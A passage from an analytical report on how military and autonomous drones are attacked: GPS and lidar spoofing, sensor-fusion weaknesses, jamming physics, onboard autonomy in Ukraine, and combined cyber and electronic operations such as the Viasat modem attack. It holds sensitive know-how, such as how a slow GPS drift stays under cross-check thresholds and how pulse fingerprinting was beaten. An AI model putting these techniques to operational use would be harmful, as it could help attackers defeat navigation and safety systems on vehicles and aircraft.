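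*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2014) treats a drone as captured once the attacker can set the position and speed that it calculates for itself. The attacker still doesn't have full control, because the autopilot keeps flying towards its own goal. They can steer the drone only by making it correct errors that don't exist. To push it east, they have to make it calculate that it has drifted west, and they need some idea of where it is trying to go.

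The same approach worked on a yacht in 2013, when Bhatti and Humphreys used a transmitter on board with the captain's permission. The false position drifted slowly to one side, and the crew steered the yacht off its real course by correcting for the drift. The crew were no better protected than the autopilot because both relied on the false position.

Both experiments used civilian GPS signals, whose format is public. Military receivers can also use encrypted GPS signals, which an outsider cannot generate. An attacker could still jam those signals, or record and rebroadcast them with a delay. The experiments are therefore good evidence about commercial drones and military drones built from commercial parts, but weaker evidence about aircraft with military receivers.

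Spoofing also happens outside experiments. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) cites a case in which spoofing interfered with US Customs and Border Protection drone missions near the Mexican border. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a recent surge in spoofing against crewed aircraft.

### False laser echoes and stray interference

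An attacker can spoof a sensor without using a radio. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture from thousands of points by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections, much as radar does with radio waves. Self-driving cars rely on it heavily, as do some military ground vehicles and drones that fly close to obstacles. Its light detector is an input, just as an antenna is, because it registers any light of the right colour that arrives at the right time.

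*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes early experiments in which researchers recorded a lidar's pulses and played them back after a delay, creating ghost walls at the wrong distance. This worked only from about one metre away. Later teams attacked moving vehicles, but only at walking pace and from about ten metres.

Much longer ranges are now possible. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack from 110 metres away on a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. An infrared camera found the lidar by the light it emitted, and a motor kept the attacking laser pointed at it. The aim was to hide objects by overwriting their echoes. The attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. The laser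 therefore had to stay on target for a little over five seconds.

Some newer lidars use a defence called pulse fingerprinting, in which they send pulses in a pattern and ignore echoes that do not match it. Sato and colleagues got past this defence by sending so many pulses that some matched by chance. A longer pattern would be harder to match but would take more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range. Manufacturers therefore cannot just copy the long keys that protect radio messages.

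The team also tested a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. With the lidar under attack, the vehicle failed to detect a mock car parked ahead and crashed into it. According to Sato and colleagues' project page, they ran this test at 5 kilometres per hour, at night, on a private road. The fast test and the crash were separate experiments, and nobody has shown a self-driving vehicle crashing at 60 kilometres per hour because of a spoofed lidar. The attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. Keeping the laser aimed at a military vehicle crossing rough ground would be harder.

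Radio waves can also disturb lidar, even though it has no antenna, because the wires and circuits inside a sensor can pick up some radio energy. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aimed electromagnetic interference instead of laser light at lidars, and found that it could affect the circuit that receives the laser light, the parts that steer the beam, and the sensors that monitor the lidar's own condition. They report that strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility did not prevent this. That testing mainly checks whether a device can work near ordinary electrical equipment, while an attacker can look for the signal that disturbs it most.

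This extends the notional drone's attack surface to components its designers never thought of as receivers. For example, if interference enters the wire between the inertial sensor and the autopilot, the autopilot may receive a reading of a rotation that never happened. Metal shielding helps but adds weight, which matters more on a small drone than on a bomber.

### Why the software accepts a false reading

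Evasion attacks exploit errors in what a model has learned, but even a model without such errors would give the wrong answer if its sensor falsely showed an empty road. The model receives only numbers, with no record of whether a parked car or an attacker's laser produced them. In the hiding attack, the missing echoes look much like open space.

A drone usually has several sensors, and its navigation software combines them according to how accurate each one normally is. Suppose satellite navigation is typically wrong by s metres, and the position from the inertial sensor is typically wrong by i metres. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives satellite navigation a weight of

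w = i² / (s² + i²)

and gives the rest to the inertial sensor. The inertial position gets worse with time, because small errors add up. If s is 3 and i has grown to 30, w is 0.99. A spoofer who shifts the satellite position by 20 metres then moves the drone's combined estimate by almost 20 metres. The software follows the false signal closely because the real signal is normally so much better than the alternative.

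The software can also use the two sensors to check each other. In this example, their positions should normally differ by about √(s² + i²), or 30 metres. A sudden jump of 500 metres is more than 16 times that and should raise an alarm, but a shift of 20 metres is well within the normal range. A slow drift is harder still to detect, because the software keeps correcting the inertial position to match the satellite position, so each new comparison starts from a position that is already partly false.

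More precise measurements make false satellite signals easier to detect. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) compares inertial readings with the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which can reveal movements of centimetres. To escape detection, a false signal has to match every bump and turn of the vehicle, which the attacker can hardly predict.

Comparing sensor readings works best when the sensors measure the same thing in different ways. A camera that recognises a river bend can expose a false GPS position, so an attacker would have to deceive the camera separately. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) suggests fitting several lidars so that an attacker would have to spoof them all at once. This helps, but lidars of the same make share the same weaknesses, so a camera or radar is probably a better check.

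A second sensor is not enough if the software gives it little weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces how one false reading leads to further errors. If an attacker uses a laser to hide an object from the lidar, and the software relies mainly on lidar, the object disappears from the combined picture. The planning software may then steer into it. The attack might fail if the software gave more weight to a camera that could still detect the object. The attacker also has to sustain the attack at close range with little interruption.

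Spoofed lidar can also mislead a vehicle about its own location, because many vehicles work out where they are by matching lidar points to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first practical attack on this process. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack by injecting false points that move. If a drone uses lidar as its backup for satellite navigation, attackers can spoof the backup as well.

Models sometimes reject false data. The 2020 survey describes experiments from 2019 in which a trained object detector made lidar spoofing harder because it did not classify a few scattered points as a car. The researchers then fooled the detector with patterns of points tailored to it.

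Drones in a group can compare positions. If one transmitter broadcasts the same false GPS signal to all of them, they will all calculate the same position, which is obviously wrong for drones flying 50 metres apart. An attacker with a more elaborate set-up could shift every drone's calculated position by the same distance and in the same direction, so that the formation still looks right. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for small inconsistencies that this attack leaves in the measured distances and speeds. They arise because the direction to a transmitter on a nearby hill differs noticeably from drone to drone, whereas real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals reach neighbouring drones from almost the same direction.

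Comparing sensors can reveal that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. If the satellite receiver and the camera disagree, the camera could be wrong, perhaps because snow has changed the landscape. A third independent sensor can help determine which to trust.

### The drone that Iran captured

The best-known claim of capturing a military drone electronically concerns an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance aircraft. On 4 December 2011, Iranian media reported that Iran's forces had brought one down. Four days later, Iranian television showed an aircraft that looked almost undamaged, with its underside hidden from view.

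NATO's command in Afghanistan at first said only that operators had lost control of a drone over the western part of the country. US officials then blamed a malfunction and said they had seen no sign that hostile action brought it down. President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for the drone back.

An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a more detailed account that month. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's control link, which made it switch to autopilot. They then sent false GPS signals so that the drone calculated that it was at its base in Afghanistan and landed in Iran. The engineer said the drone's underside was damaged because the two places differed slightly in altitude.

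The engineer described jamming followed by spoofing, though people often call this a hack. In that account, nobody broke into the drone's software, and the engineer said they had not needed to crack the control signals.

The Texas experiment six months later made the story more plausible by showing that false signals could move a drone on autopilot. But bringing a small civilian helicopter towards the ground is much easier than landing a large military aircraft at a chosen spot. The RQ-170 presumably had a military GPS receiver and a good inertial sensor. Some analysts suggested that Iran had jammed the encrypted signals to make the receiver fall back on civilian signals, which Iran could forge. This would work only if the receiver's designers had allowed that fallback, and no public evidence shows that they had.

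The American explanation is also incomplete. A malfunction could have cut the control link, but officials never explained publicly how a drone without a working link came down nearly intact more than 200 kilometres inside Iran. It may have glided or flown level until it touched flat desert, which would also explain a damaged underside.

Iran later released video that it said came from the drone's memory, and it built aircraft of a similar shape. This evidence supports its claim to have captured and studied an RQ-170, but doesn't show how the drone came down. Comparing the positions the drone calculated in its last hour with its real path could show whether someone had spoofed it, but neither Iran nor the United States has published records of those positions.

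## Does onboard autonomy protect drones from jamming?

Jamming only works against a signal that the drone needs. Onboard autonomy is software that lets a drone navigate, find a target or steer without outside help. It gives real protection because the drone needs fewer signals. But many autonomous drones still need satellite navigation, and the cameras and computers that replace radio links have their own weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

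### Why a nearby jammer wins

A radio wave spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance, the same power covers four times the area, so an antenna collects a quarter as much of it. In free space, received power therefore falls with the square of the distance. When an operator and a jammer both transmit to a drone, the ratio of jamming to wanted signal is

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power that the jammer and the operator radiate towards the drone, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from it.

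Suppose the drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer, and the operator and jammer radiate equal power towards it. The jamming arrives (10/1)² = 100 times stronger than the commands, a difference of 20 decibels (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). To match the jamming, the operator would have to radiate 100 times more power and would be easier to locate as a result.

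Jamming gets stronger relative to the operator's signal as the drone approaches a defended target. If a jammer beside the target and an operator 11 kilometres away transmit at the same power, their signals are equally strong at the halfway point. One kilometre from the target, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the operator's signal, and at 100 metres it is about 12,000 times stronger. Real ranges vary a lot because hills and buildings can block either signal, and power close to the ground usually falls faster than the square of the distance.

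Changing frequency makes a radio link harder to jam. If the link hops among 50 channels in an order the enemy can't predict, the jammer has to spread its power over all 50, and only a fiftieth of it lands on the channel in use. In the first example, the jamming would then be twice as strong as the commands instead of 100 times. A jammer that detects each hop and follows it quickly enough can still concentrate its power on the channel in use. *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes both sides in Ukraine jumping around the spectrum to jam and avoid each other, increasingly with the help of AI.

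By the same formula, a jammer 10 kilometres from the drone has a far bigger advantage over navigation satellites, which are 20,000 kilometres away. The jammer is 2,000 times closer, so at equal radiated power its signal arrives 4 million times stronger.

### The early figures from Ukraine

In May 2023, RUSI's *Meatgrinder* put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. The losses include drones that crashed or that soldiers shot down, so they don't measure the effect of jamming, although people often cite the two figures together.

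Excalibur, an American artillery shell, has no pilot or control link, but it steers by GPS. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a congressional subcommittee that 70 per cent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. The shells failed because they depended on satellite navigation, as does a drone that flies itself by GPS.

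Patt credits the figure to Jack Watling of RUSI, who also co-wrote *Meatgrinder*, so the two sources are not independent. The testimony doesn't include the number of shells or how the hits were counted. War on the Rocks also reports that Russian jamming drastically reduced the effectiveness of Western precision weapons, which supports the direction of the change but not the exact numbers.

Patt also told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before its users had to reprogram or replace it. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had an "efficiency" of about 50 per cent, compared with under 20 per cent for units that had to wait for a company to do it. Patt doesn't define efficiency, but the gap suggests that fast software changes mattered a lot, with or without AI.

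### Fibre, maps and the final approach

The simplest defence against jamming is to keep the human pilot but replace the radio link with a cable. As it flies, a fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre that carries commands and video as pulses of light. Jammers can't drown out these pulses, and direction finders have no radio control signal to trace. Armies have similarly guided missiles by wire for decades.

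The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russian fibre-optic drones created new problems for Ukraine from mid-2024. Both sides turned to fibre while they struggled to get machine vision to work, and Ukraine was still rushing to match Russian production in mid-2025. The first widespread fix for jamming was therefore a cable rather than AI, but the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

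Visual navigation replaces satellite signals with a camera. Software tracks how features on the ground shift from one frame to the next and works out how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so the software also compares the view with a stored map or satellite photograph and corrects the position whenever it finds a match. If the error is 1 per cent of the distance flown, a drone that finds no match over 30 kilometres of fresh snow will be about 300 metres off.

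Russian and Ukrainian developers say they have drones that can navigate despite jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia's Tyuvik attack drone reportedly uses stored maps and image recognition to fly without satellite navigation or a pilot's signal. A Ukrainian "mother drone", which carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres, navigates with cameras and inertial sensors. Both descriptions come from the developers or from officials promoting the drones.

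For an automatic final approach, the pilot flies the drone to the target area and marks a target on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, looks for it in each new frame, and steers to keep it in view. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone carries on towards the target. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, AI flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres this way. At 100 kilometres per hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds.

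Final-approach software guides a drone in the last seconds of flight, when a jammer beside the target is strongest, but the jammer may be somewhere else. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line, so drones could lose contact soon after launch. Another manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. If the link fails three kilometres from the target, the pilot has not yet marked it and the software has nothing to follow.

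The drone then has to cross the gap by visual navigation and find the target itself. A position error of 300 metres might still leave the target in view of the camera, but an error of a kilometre probably would not.

### How far autonomy has spread

The most optimistic figure comes from a March 2025 publication by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls full autonomy an aspiration and says that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack.

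Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told reporters it was still "raw", performed only moderately well on front-line drones, and had trouble following moving targets. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

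The two assessments are partly compatible, because Bondar described the performance of equipped drones, while the Institute mainly described how few there were. But a system that hits 70 to 80 per cent of the time would be unlikely to get such a lukewarm review, so Bondar's figure probably describes favourable cases. The manufacturer said that final-approach software normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, while quadcopters struggled to get close enough to use it.

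By mid-2026, autonomous final approach had become more routine, but pilots still flew most drones (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, Reuters). Valle (2026) gave a similar account in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, published in a Norwegian engineering magazine, and added that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military.

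In August an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish a mission after Russian jamming had cut their link to the pilot. According to the news site LB.ua (2026), Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses a drone that can pick out a target, lock onto it and fly into it with or without a pilot. The drone, called Bumblebee, comes from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat.

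Russia seems to have gone further in removing the pilot. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert saw Russian forces using a group of six drones that reportedly navigated by camera and chose their own targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones of this type a day, in groups of two to six.

In early July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, described a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, that had hit a Ukrainian facility. It had no control antenna, only a camera and a computer (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*). According to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews (2026), Beskrestnov said Russia had begun to use this version in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia.

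On 6 July one of these drones exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular gas station, and its software chose a target in the last stretch of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

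Whether this counts as full autonomy depends on the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in 2026, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", a drone that can plan and carry out a whole mission from a goal. Yet it later warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The Zaporizhzhia drone would not meet the stricter definition, because people chose the gas station. But it apparently needed no signal from them after launch, so jamming a control link would not have stopped it.

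The Institute's 2025 assessment is therefore out of date on this point, at least for Russia. It is much less clear how many such drones Russia has. The claim that it has large numbers rests on Beskrestnov, and the two sides together launch thousands of drones a day, most of them flown remotely by pilots.

### What the replacements cost

| Dependency removed | What replaces it | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
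| Radio control link | A glass fibre, with a pilot at the other end | The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range |
| Radio control link | An onboard computer that carries out the mission | Nobody can correct or recall the drone; the enemy can capture the computer; microwave weapons can disrupt it |
| Satellite navigation | A camera, stored maps and an inertial sensor | Outdated maps, featureless ground, fog, darkness, and lasers that dazzle the camera |
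| Human aim | A tracker or a trained model | Decoys, camouflage, smoke and ordinary recognition errors |

A drone that replaces all three dependencies may rely on its camera for almost everything. The Molniya that Beskrestnov described would have to use the same camera to follow its route, find the target and aim. A laser that dazzles the camera could interrupt all of these at once. But keeping a laser on a small, fast drone is difficult, and the inertial sensor can hold a course for a few seconds while the camera recovers.

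Decoys fool human pilots too, but a pilot may notice that a "tank" has left no tracks, or hear from an intelligence officer that it hasn't moved for a week. A drone without a link has only the information engineers loaded before launch. Suppose its software hits whatever it aims at 75 per cent of the time but can't tell one real launcher from three decoys. Its chance of hitting the real one is then 0.75 × 1/4, or about 19 per cent, which is within the range Bondar gave for drones without autonomy.

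Camouflage may also work. RUSI reported in 2023 that thermal camouflage and other changes had made Russian tanks much harder to detect from a distance. The Institute for the Study of War noted that footage of the Lancet-3 showed it hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but never attacking camouflaged targets. The footage is a poor sample because Russia chose what to publish, but that choice probably favours the drone.

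A drone without a link also has to carry the data and code it needs, and the enemy may recover them with the drone. In the Zaporizhzhia case, researchers examined unencrypted data on the drone's computer and found images of terrain and code listing the types of object it would attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the code was readable. Defenders could use the images to work out where similar drones might fly, and the list to decide which objects to cover or imitate.

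Encryption would make this harder but not impossible. A drone with no link can't get the key from its base, so the key has to be on board or the operators have to load it just before launch. Special hardware can protect a key even when an enemy has the device, although a manufacturer of cheap disposable drones may not include it.

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a civilian module that Nvidia sells for several hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Autonomy therefore adds a dependence on foreign chips. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) also describes this dependence in Russia's growing use of Chinese components for AI drones. So far this has been a weak constraint. The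 Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began.

Microwave weapons attack a drone's electronics directly. They have to create enough voltage in its wires and circuits to disrupt or burn them, whereas a jammer has to overpower a faint signal in a receiver. A microwave weapon doesn't need the drone to have an antenna, so removing the radio gives no protection. One weapon can also affect several drones in its beam at once. In April 2025 the British government announced that soldiers in a test-range trial had used an experimental radio-wave weapon to bring down two swarms in a single engagement.

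Distance limits these weapons even more than it limits jammers, because damaging a circuit takes far more power than drowning out a signal. A weapon that can disable a drone at 300 metres needs about 11 times as much power to do the same at a kilometre. The beam may also affect friendly electronics in its path.

Shielding would help, but Kunertova expects its weight, its cost and the loss of flying time to make it difficult to add. Participants in her workshop ranked possible NATO responses to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and ranked directed-energy weapons, which include microwaves and lasers, below missiles, guns and cyber operations. They were judging the risk of escalation, so their ranking is weak evidence of which weapons would work best.

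### Lone drones with a preset target

Autonomy helps most when a drone flies alone to a target chosen before launch. The drone doesn't need a control link and can fly without transmitting. Jamming can still send it off course if it navigates by satellite. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Russia's newer long-range drones and cruise missiles navigate by themselves, so Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation rather than an operator's link.

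Russia is responding with better antennas. Mukhina reported that its drones were expected to carry 20-element antennas from September 2026. Each element receives a jammer's signal at a slightly different moment, so a processor can combine the elements' signals to cancel those from the jammer's direction while still receiving signals from most of the sky. In theory, 20 elements can cancel jammers in up to 19 directions. Ukraine would therefore need more jammers, spread further apart, or much more power.

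The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026 are the clearest example of jamming that worked against GPS and radio control but not against onboard guidance. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov wrote that one electronic warfare "dome" kept long-range Shahed drones from using GPS to hit their targets in the city, and another stopped those that operators controlled by radio. Drones with autonomous guidance kept striking, practically "at random".

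If that is accurate, autonomy allowed the drones to reach the city but not to hit chosen targets reliably. This would be a serious failure in an attack on a particular bunker, but it makes much less difference to people living in a city. The drone attack on Kyiv on 2 December killed at least nine people. Beskrestnov advises the government on these defences, so he has a reason to present them as working. A hit that looks random from the ground may also have had an intended target.

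Ballistic missiles also fly to preset targets without a pilot. MacDonald and Nikolaienko report that Night Watch, a Ukrainian jamming unit, says its Lima system brought down two of them earlier in 2026. The missiles were heading for a government site in Kyiv and crashed into the Dnipro River. Around that time, navigation apps on many phones in the city showed their users as being in Peru.

The phones are good evidence that someone was broadcasting false satellite signals, but they don't prove that these signals diverted the missiles. A ballistic missile normally also has an inertial system, which radio signals can't jam, and it could miss because of a fault. The claim is plausible if the missiles used satellite signals to correct their course, but settling it would require data from their guidance computers.

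### Drones that a human must supervise

A drone that must get a person's approval before attacking needs a communications link to do so. Jamming can block the request or the reply, though it can't take over the drone. If the software follows the approval requirement, the drone doesn't attack, so the jammer protects the target even though the autopilot still works. CSIS calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems.

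Autonomy can still help, because a supervisor needs much less data than a pilot. Live video might take 2 million bits per second, while a small still picture followed by a yes or no might need only 2,000. A radio that sends a thousand times more slowly can put a thousand times more energy into each bit, which lets it tolerate up to 30 decibels more jamming if its designers take full advantage of this. In the example at the start of this section, where the jammer had an advantage of 20 decibels, the video would fail but the still picture could get through.

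The supervisor could also approve the target before the drone enters the jammed area. But if a bus then stopped beside the target, nobody could call off the attack. The longer the drone flies after the approval, the more likely it is that the situation has changed since the supervisor assessed it.

American rules may make this choice harder. *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor the results and take corrective action. If "monitor" means watching live, a drone built to work without a link can't meet this requirement while it is jammed. The drone might comply if people can review each mission afterwards and change the software before the next one.

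The notional reconnaissance drone has a similar problem, though it is unarmed. Autonomy could keep it flying and recording through heavy jamming, but its pictures would reach headquarters only after it landed, and by then the tanks it recorded might have moved.

### Swarms that exchange data

A swarm needs radio or some other link between its members, but these links can be hard to jam because the drones are close together. If two drones are 100 metres apart and a jammer of equal power is a kilometre away, the neighbour's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the jamming. A remote operator has the opposite problem when the jammer is closer to the drone than the operator is. But a truck can carry a far more powerful transmitter than a small drone can. With 1,000 times the drone's power, the jamming would be 10 times stronger than the neighbour's signal at one kilometre, and the two would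 be equal at about 3.2 kilometres.

Drones in a swarm can fly closer together to strengthen the links between them, but this makes the swarm an easier target for a microwave weapon. Their transmissions can also give away the swarm's position, even if it has no contact with an operator.

In May 2025, a Ukrainian expert saw Russian drones with wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another. Drones can do this with cameras instead of radio, which would make such a group harder to jam. But a drone's colour does not show the others which target it has chosen, unless they are following a plan set before launch.

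A swarm that loses the links between its drones is less effective because the drones can no longer coordinate. For example, six drones that can divide six targets among themselves can attack all six. If each drone instead picks a target at random, they will attack about four different targets on average, and some drones will be wasted on targets that others have already hit. Drones running the same software from similar positions may do worse than random, because they are likely to prefer the same target.

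## What happens when cyber and electronic attacks are combined?

An enemy can use jamming and hacking against the same drone so that each makes the other easier. Jamming can force it onto a weaker link, hackers can steal files that show the jamming crew how the drone's radio behaves, and radio noise can make an intrusion look like ordinary interference. All three are plausible, but public reports of real operations mostly show attackers using several methods side by side rather than using one to support another.

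### How one attack can help another

Suppose the notional drone has an encrypted radio as its main control link and a commercial satellite link as its backup. Hackers have broken into the satellite company's network, but they can do little to the drone while it uses its main radio, which might be 98 per cent of its flying time. Jamming that radio lets the enemy choose when the drone switches to the satellite link. If the owner encrypts commands all the way from the ground station to the drone, the hackers may still be unable to forge them, but they can cut the link. Without the hackers, the jamming would achieve little, because the backup would still work.

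Whether the combined attack works depends on what the drone does when it loses its main radio. If it is programmed to fly home without trying the backup, the hack has no effect.

An intrusion can also help a jammer. If an intruder copies a radio's hopping order from the ground station, the jammer no longer has to spread its power over all the channels. With 50 channels, that makes the jamming on the channel in use 50 times stronger, a gain of 17 decibels. The owner can limit the damage by changing the order before each flight, but a stolen design document stays useful for longer. The intruder can also tell the jamming crew whether the jamming works. The crew don't know what the drone receives, but an intruder with access to the operator's screen will see the video freeze.

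Routine jamming can hide an intrusion. If operators lose the link to jamming ten times a day and an intruder's code causes an eleventh loss, they have little reason to investigate that one. But jamming also warns operators that an attack is under way. Careful operators might respond by changing keys or switching to a spare laptop, which could shut the intruder out.

In a sequence like the one with the satellite backup, every step has to work. To use invented figures, if the jamming succeeds nine times in ten and the intrusion six times in ten, and the two are independent, the sequence succeeds 54 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs only one of the two to work succeeds 96 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks if both methods are based on the same wrong assumption about a radar, because they would then tend to fail together. Still, a commander might prefer to use methods side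 by side, which American generals call "layering", rather than in sequence for this reason.

### Grading four operations

The table grades what is publicly known about four operations. "Officially confirmed" means a government or the owner of the attacked system has acknowledged it on the record. "Credibly reported" means informed sources agree and the known facts fit their account. "Alleged" means the claim rests on unnamed sources or an interested party, and a simpler explanation is still possible.

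| Operation | Cyber part | Electronic part | Were the two coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli strike in Syria, September 2007 | Attack on the air defence network: alleged | Jamming of air defences: credibly reported | Alleged |
| Attack on Viasat's modems, February 2022 | Intrusion and disabling of modems: officially confirmed | None known | No evidence of it |
| US raid in Venezuela, January 2026 | Spying and unspecified effects: officially confirmed. Blackout: alleged | Participation of jamming aircraft: officially confirmed. Satellite jamming: credibly reported | Officially confirmed, without details |
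| War with Iran, 2026 | Disruption of communications and sensors: officially confirmed, without details. Access to cameras: credibly reported | Use of satellite jammers: credibly reported | Officially confirmed for cyber and space operations, without details |

None of the accounts of these cyber and electronic attacks names an AI component as a target.

### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft flew through Syria's air defences and destroyed a building that international inspectors later judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. Israel did not claim responsibility until March 2018, according to *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a case file from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE. How the aircraft got through undetected is still disputed.

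The most detailed early account is *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007), an article in Aviation Week. US analysts told the magazine that Israel hit a single radar site near the Turkish border with what appeared to be a mix of electronic attack and precision bombs. Almost immediately, Syria's whole radar system went off the air. The analysts said that some of the attack was "brute-force jamming", and that Syria's defences were vulnerable because they were centralised and depended on dedicated radio links. They also said Israel had entered Syrian networks, both by radio from the air and through links between computers.

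If the last part is true, Israel's operation in Syria was an early wartime case of an RF-enabled cyberattack. Fulghum and colleagues compare Israel's equipment to Suter, an American system in which one aircraft sends data into enemy antennas while another listens for signs that the data is having the intended effect. But the similarity doesn't show what Israel did that night. CCDCOE's case file doesn't independently confirm the attack on the radar site, because it relies on earlier reporting by Fulghum and Wall.

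Speaking about network attack technology in general, the director general of Israel's defence ministry told Aviation Week that he had once doubted it, "But we did it." A retired officer explained part of the success more simply, saying Syria had kept the building so secret that it assigned too few air defences to it. That would not explain why radars failed across the country, although bombing one site and jamming a centralised network might.

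### Viasat, 2022

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is the best documented of the four because the company published its own findings. Its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two attacks that overlapped on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Just after 3 a.m. UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic. Staff forced these modems offline, but others took their place for several hours. Meanwhile, an intruder had used a misconfigured remote-access device to get into the part of the network that manages customers' modems. From there the intruder sent legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network and did not reconnect.

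Viasat doesn't say whether the flood was meant to distract its staff, and it may have been only a second way of cutting people off. Of the four cases, this is still the closest to noise covering an intrusion, though the noise was network traffic rather than radio interference. The attack disabled a satellite service without jamming, and Viasat found no sign that anyone had interfered with the satellite itself.

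A drone crew relying on one of these modems would have lost its link much as if someone had jammed it. Jamming would have ended when the transmitter was switched off, but these modems needed a factory reset, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online sooner. The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, most of them out of range of any jammer at the front.

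In May 2022, the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. The attack's military value is less certain. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists a Reuters report from March 2022 in which a Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military had used the modems mainly as a backup to landlines. To get the full military effect, an attacker would have had to cut the landlines too.

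### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, US forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that as the helicopters approached the coast, Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies began layering effects to "create a pathway overhead" (Breaking Defense, *Overwatch from space cyber ops foundational to Maduro mission*, 2026).

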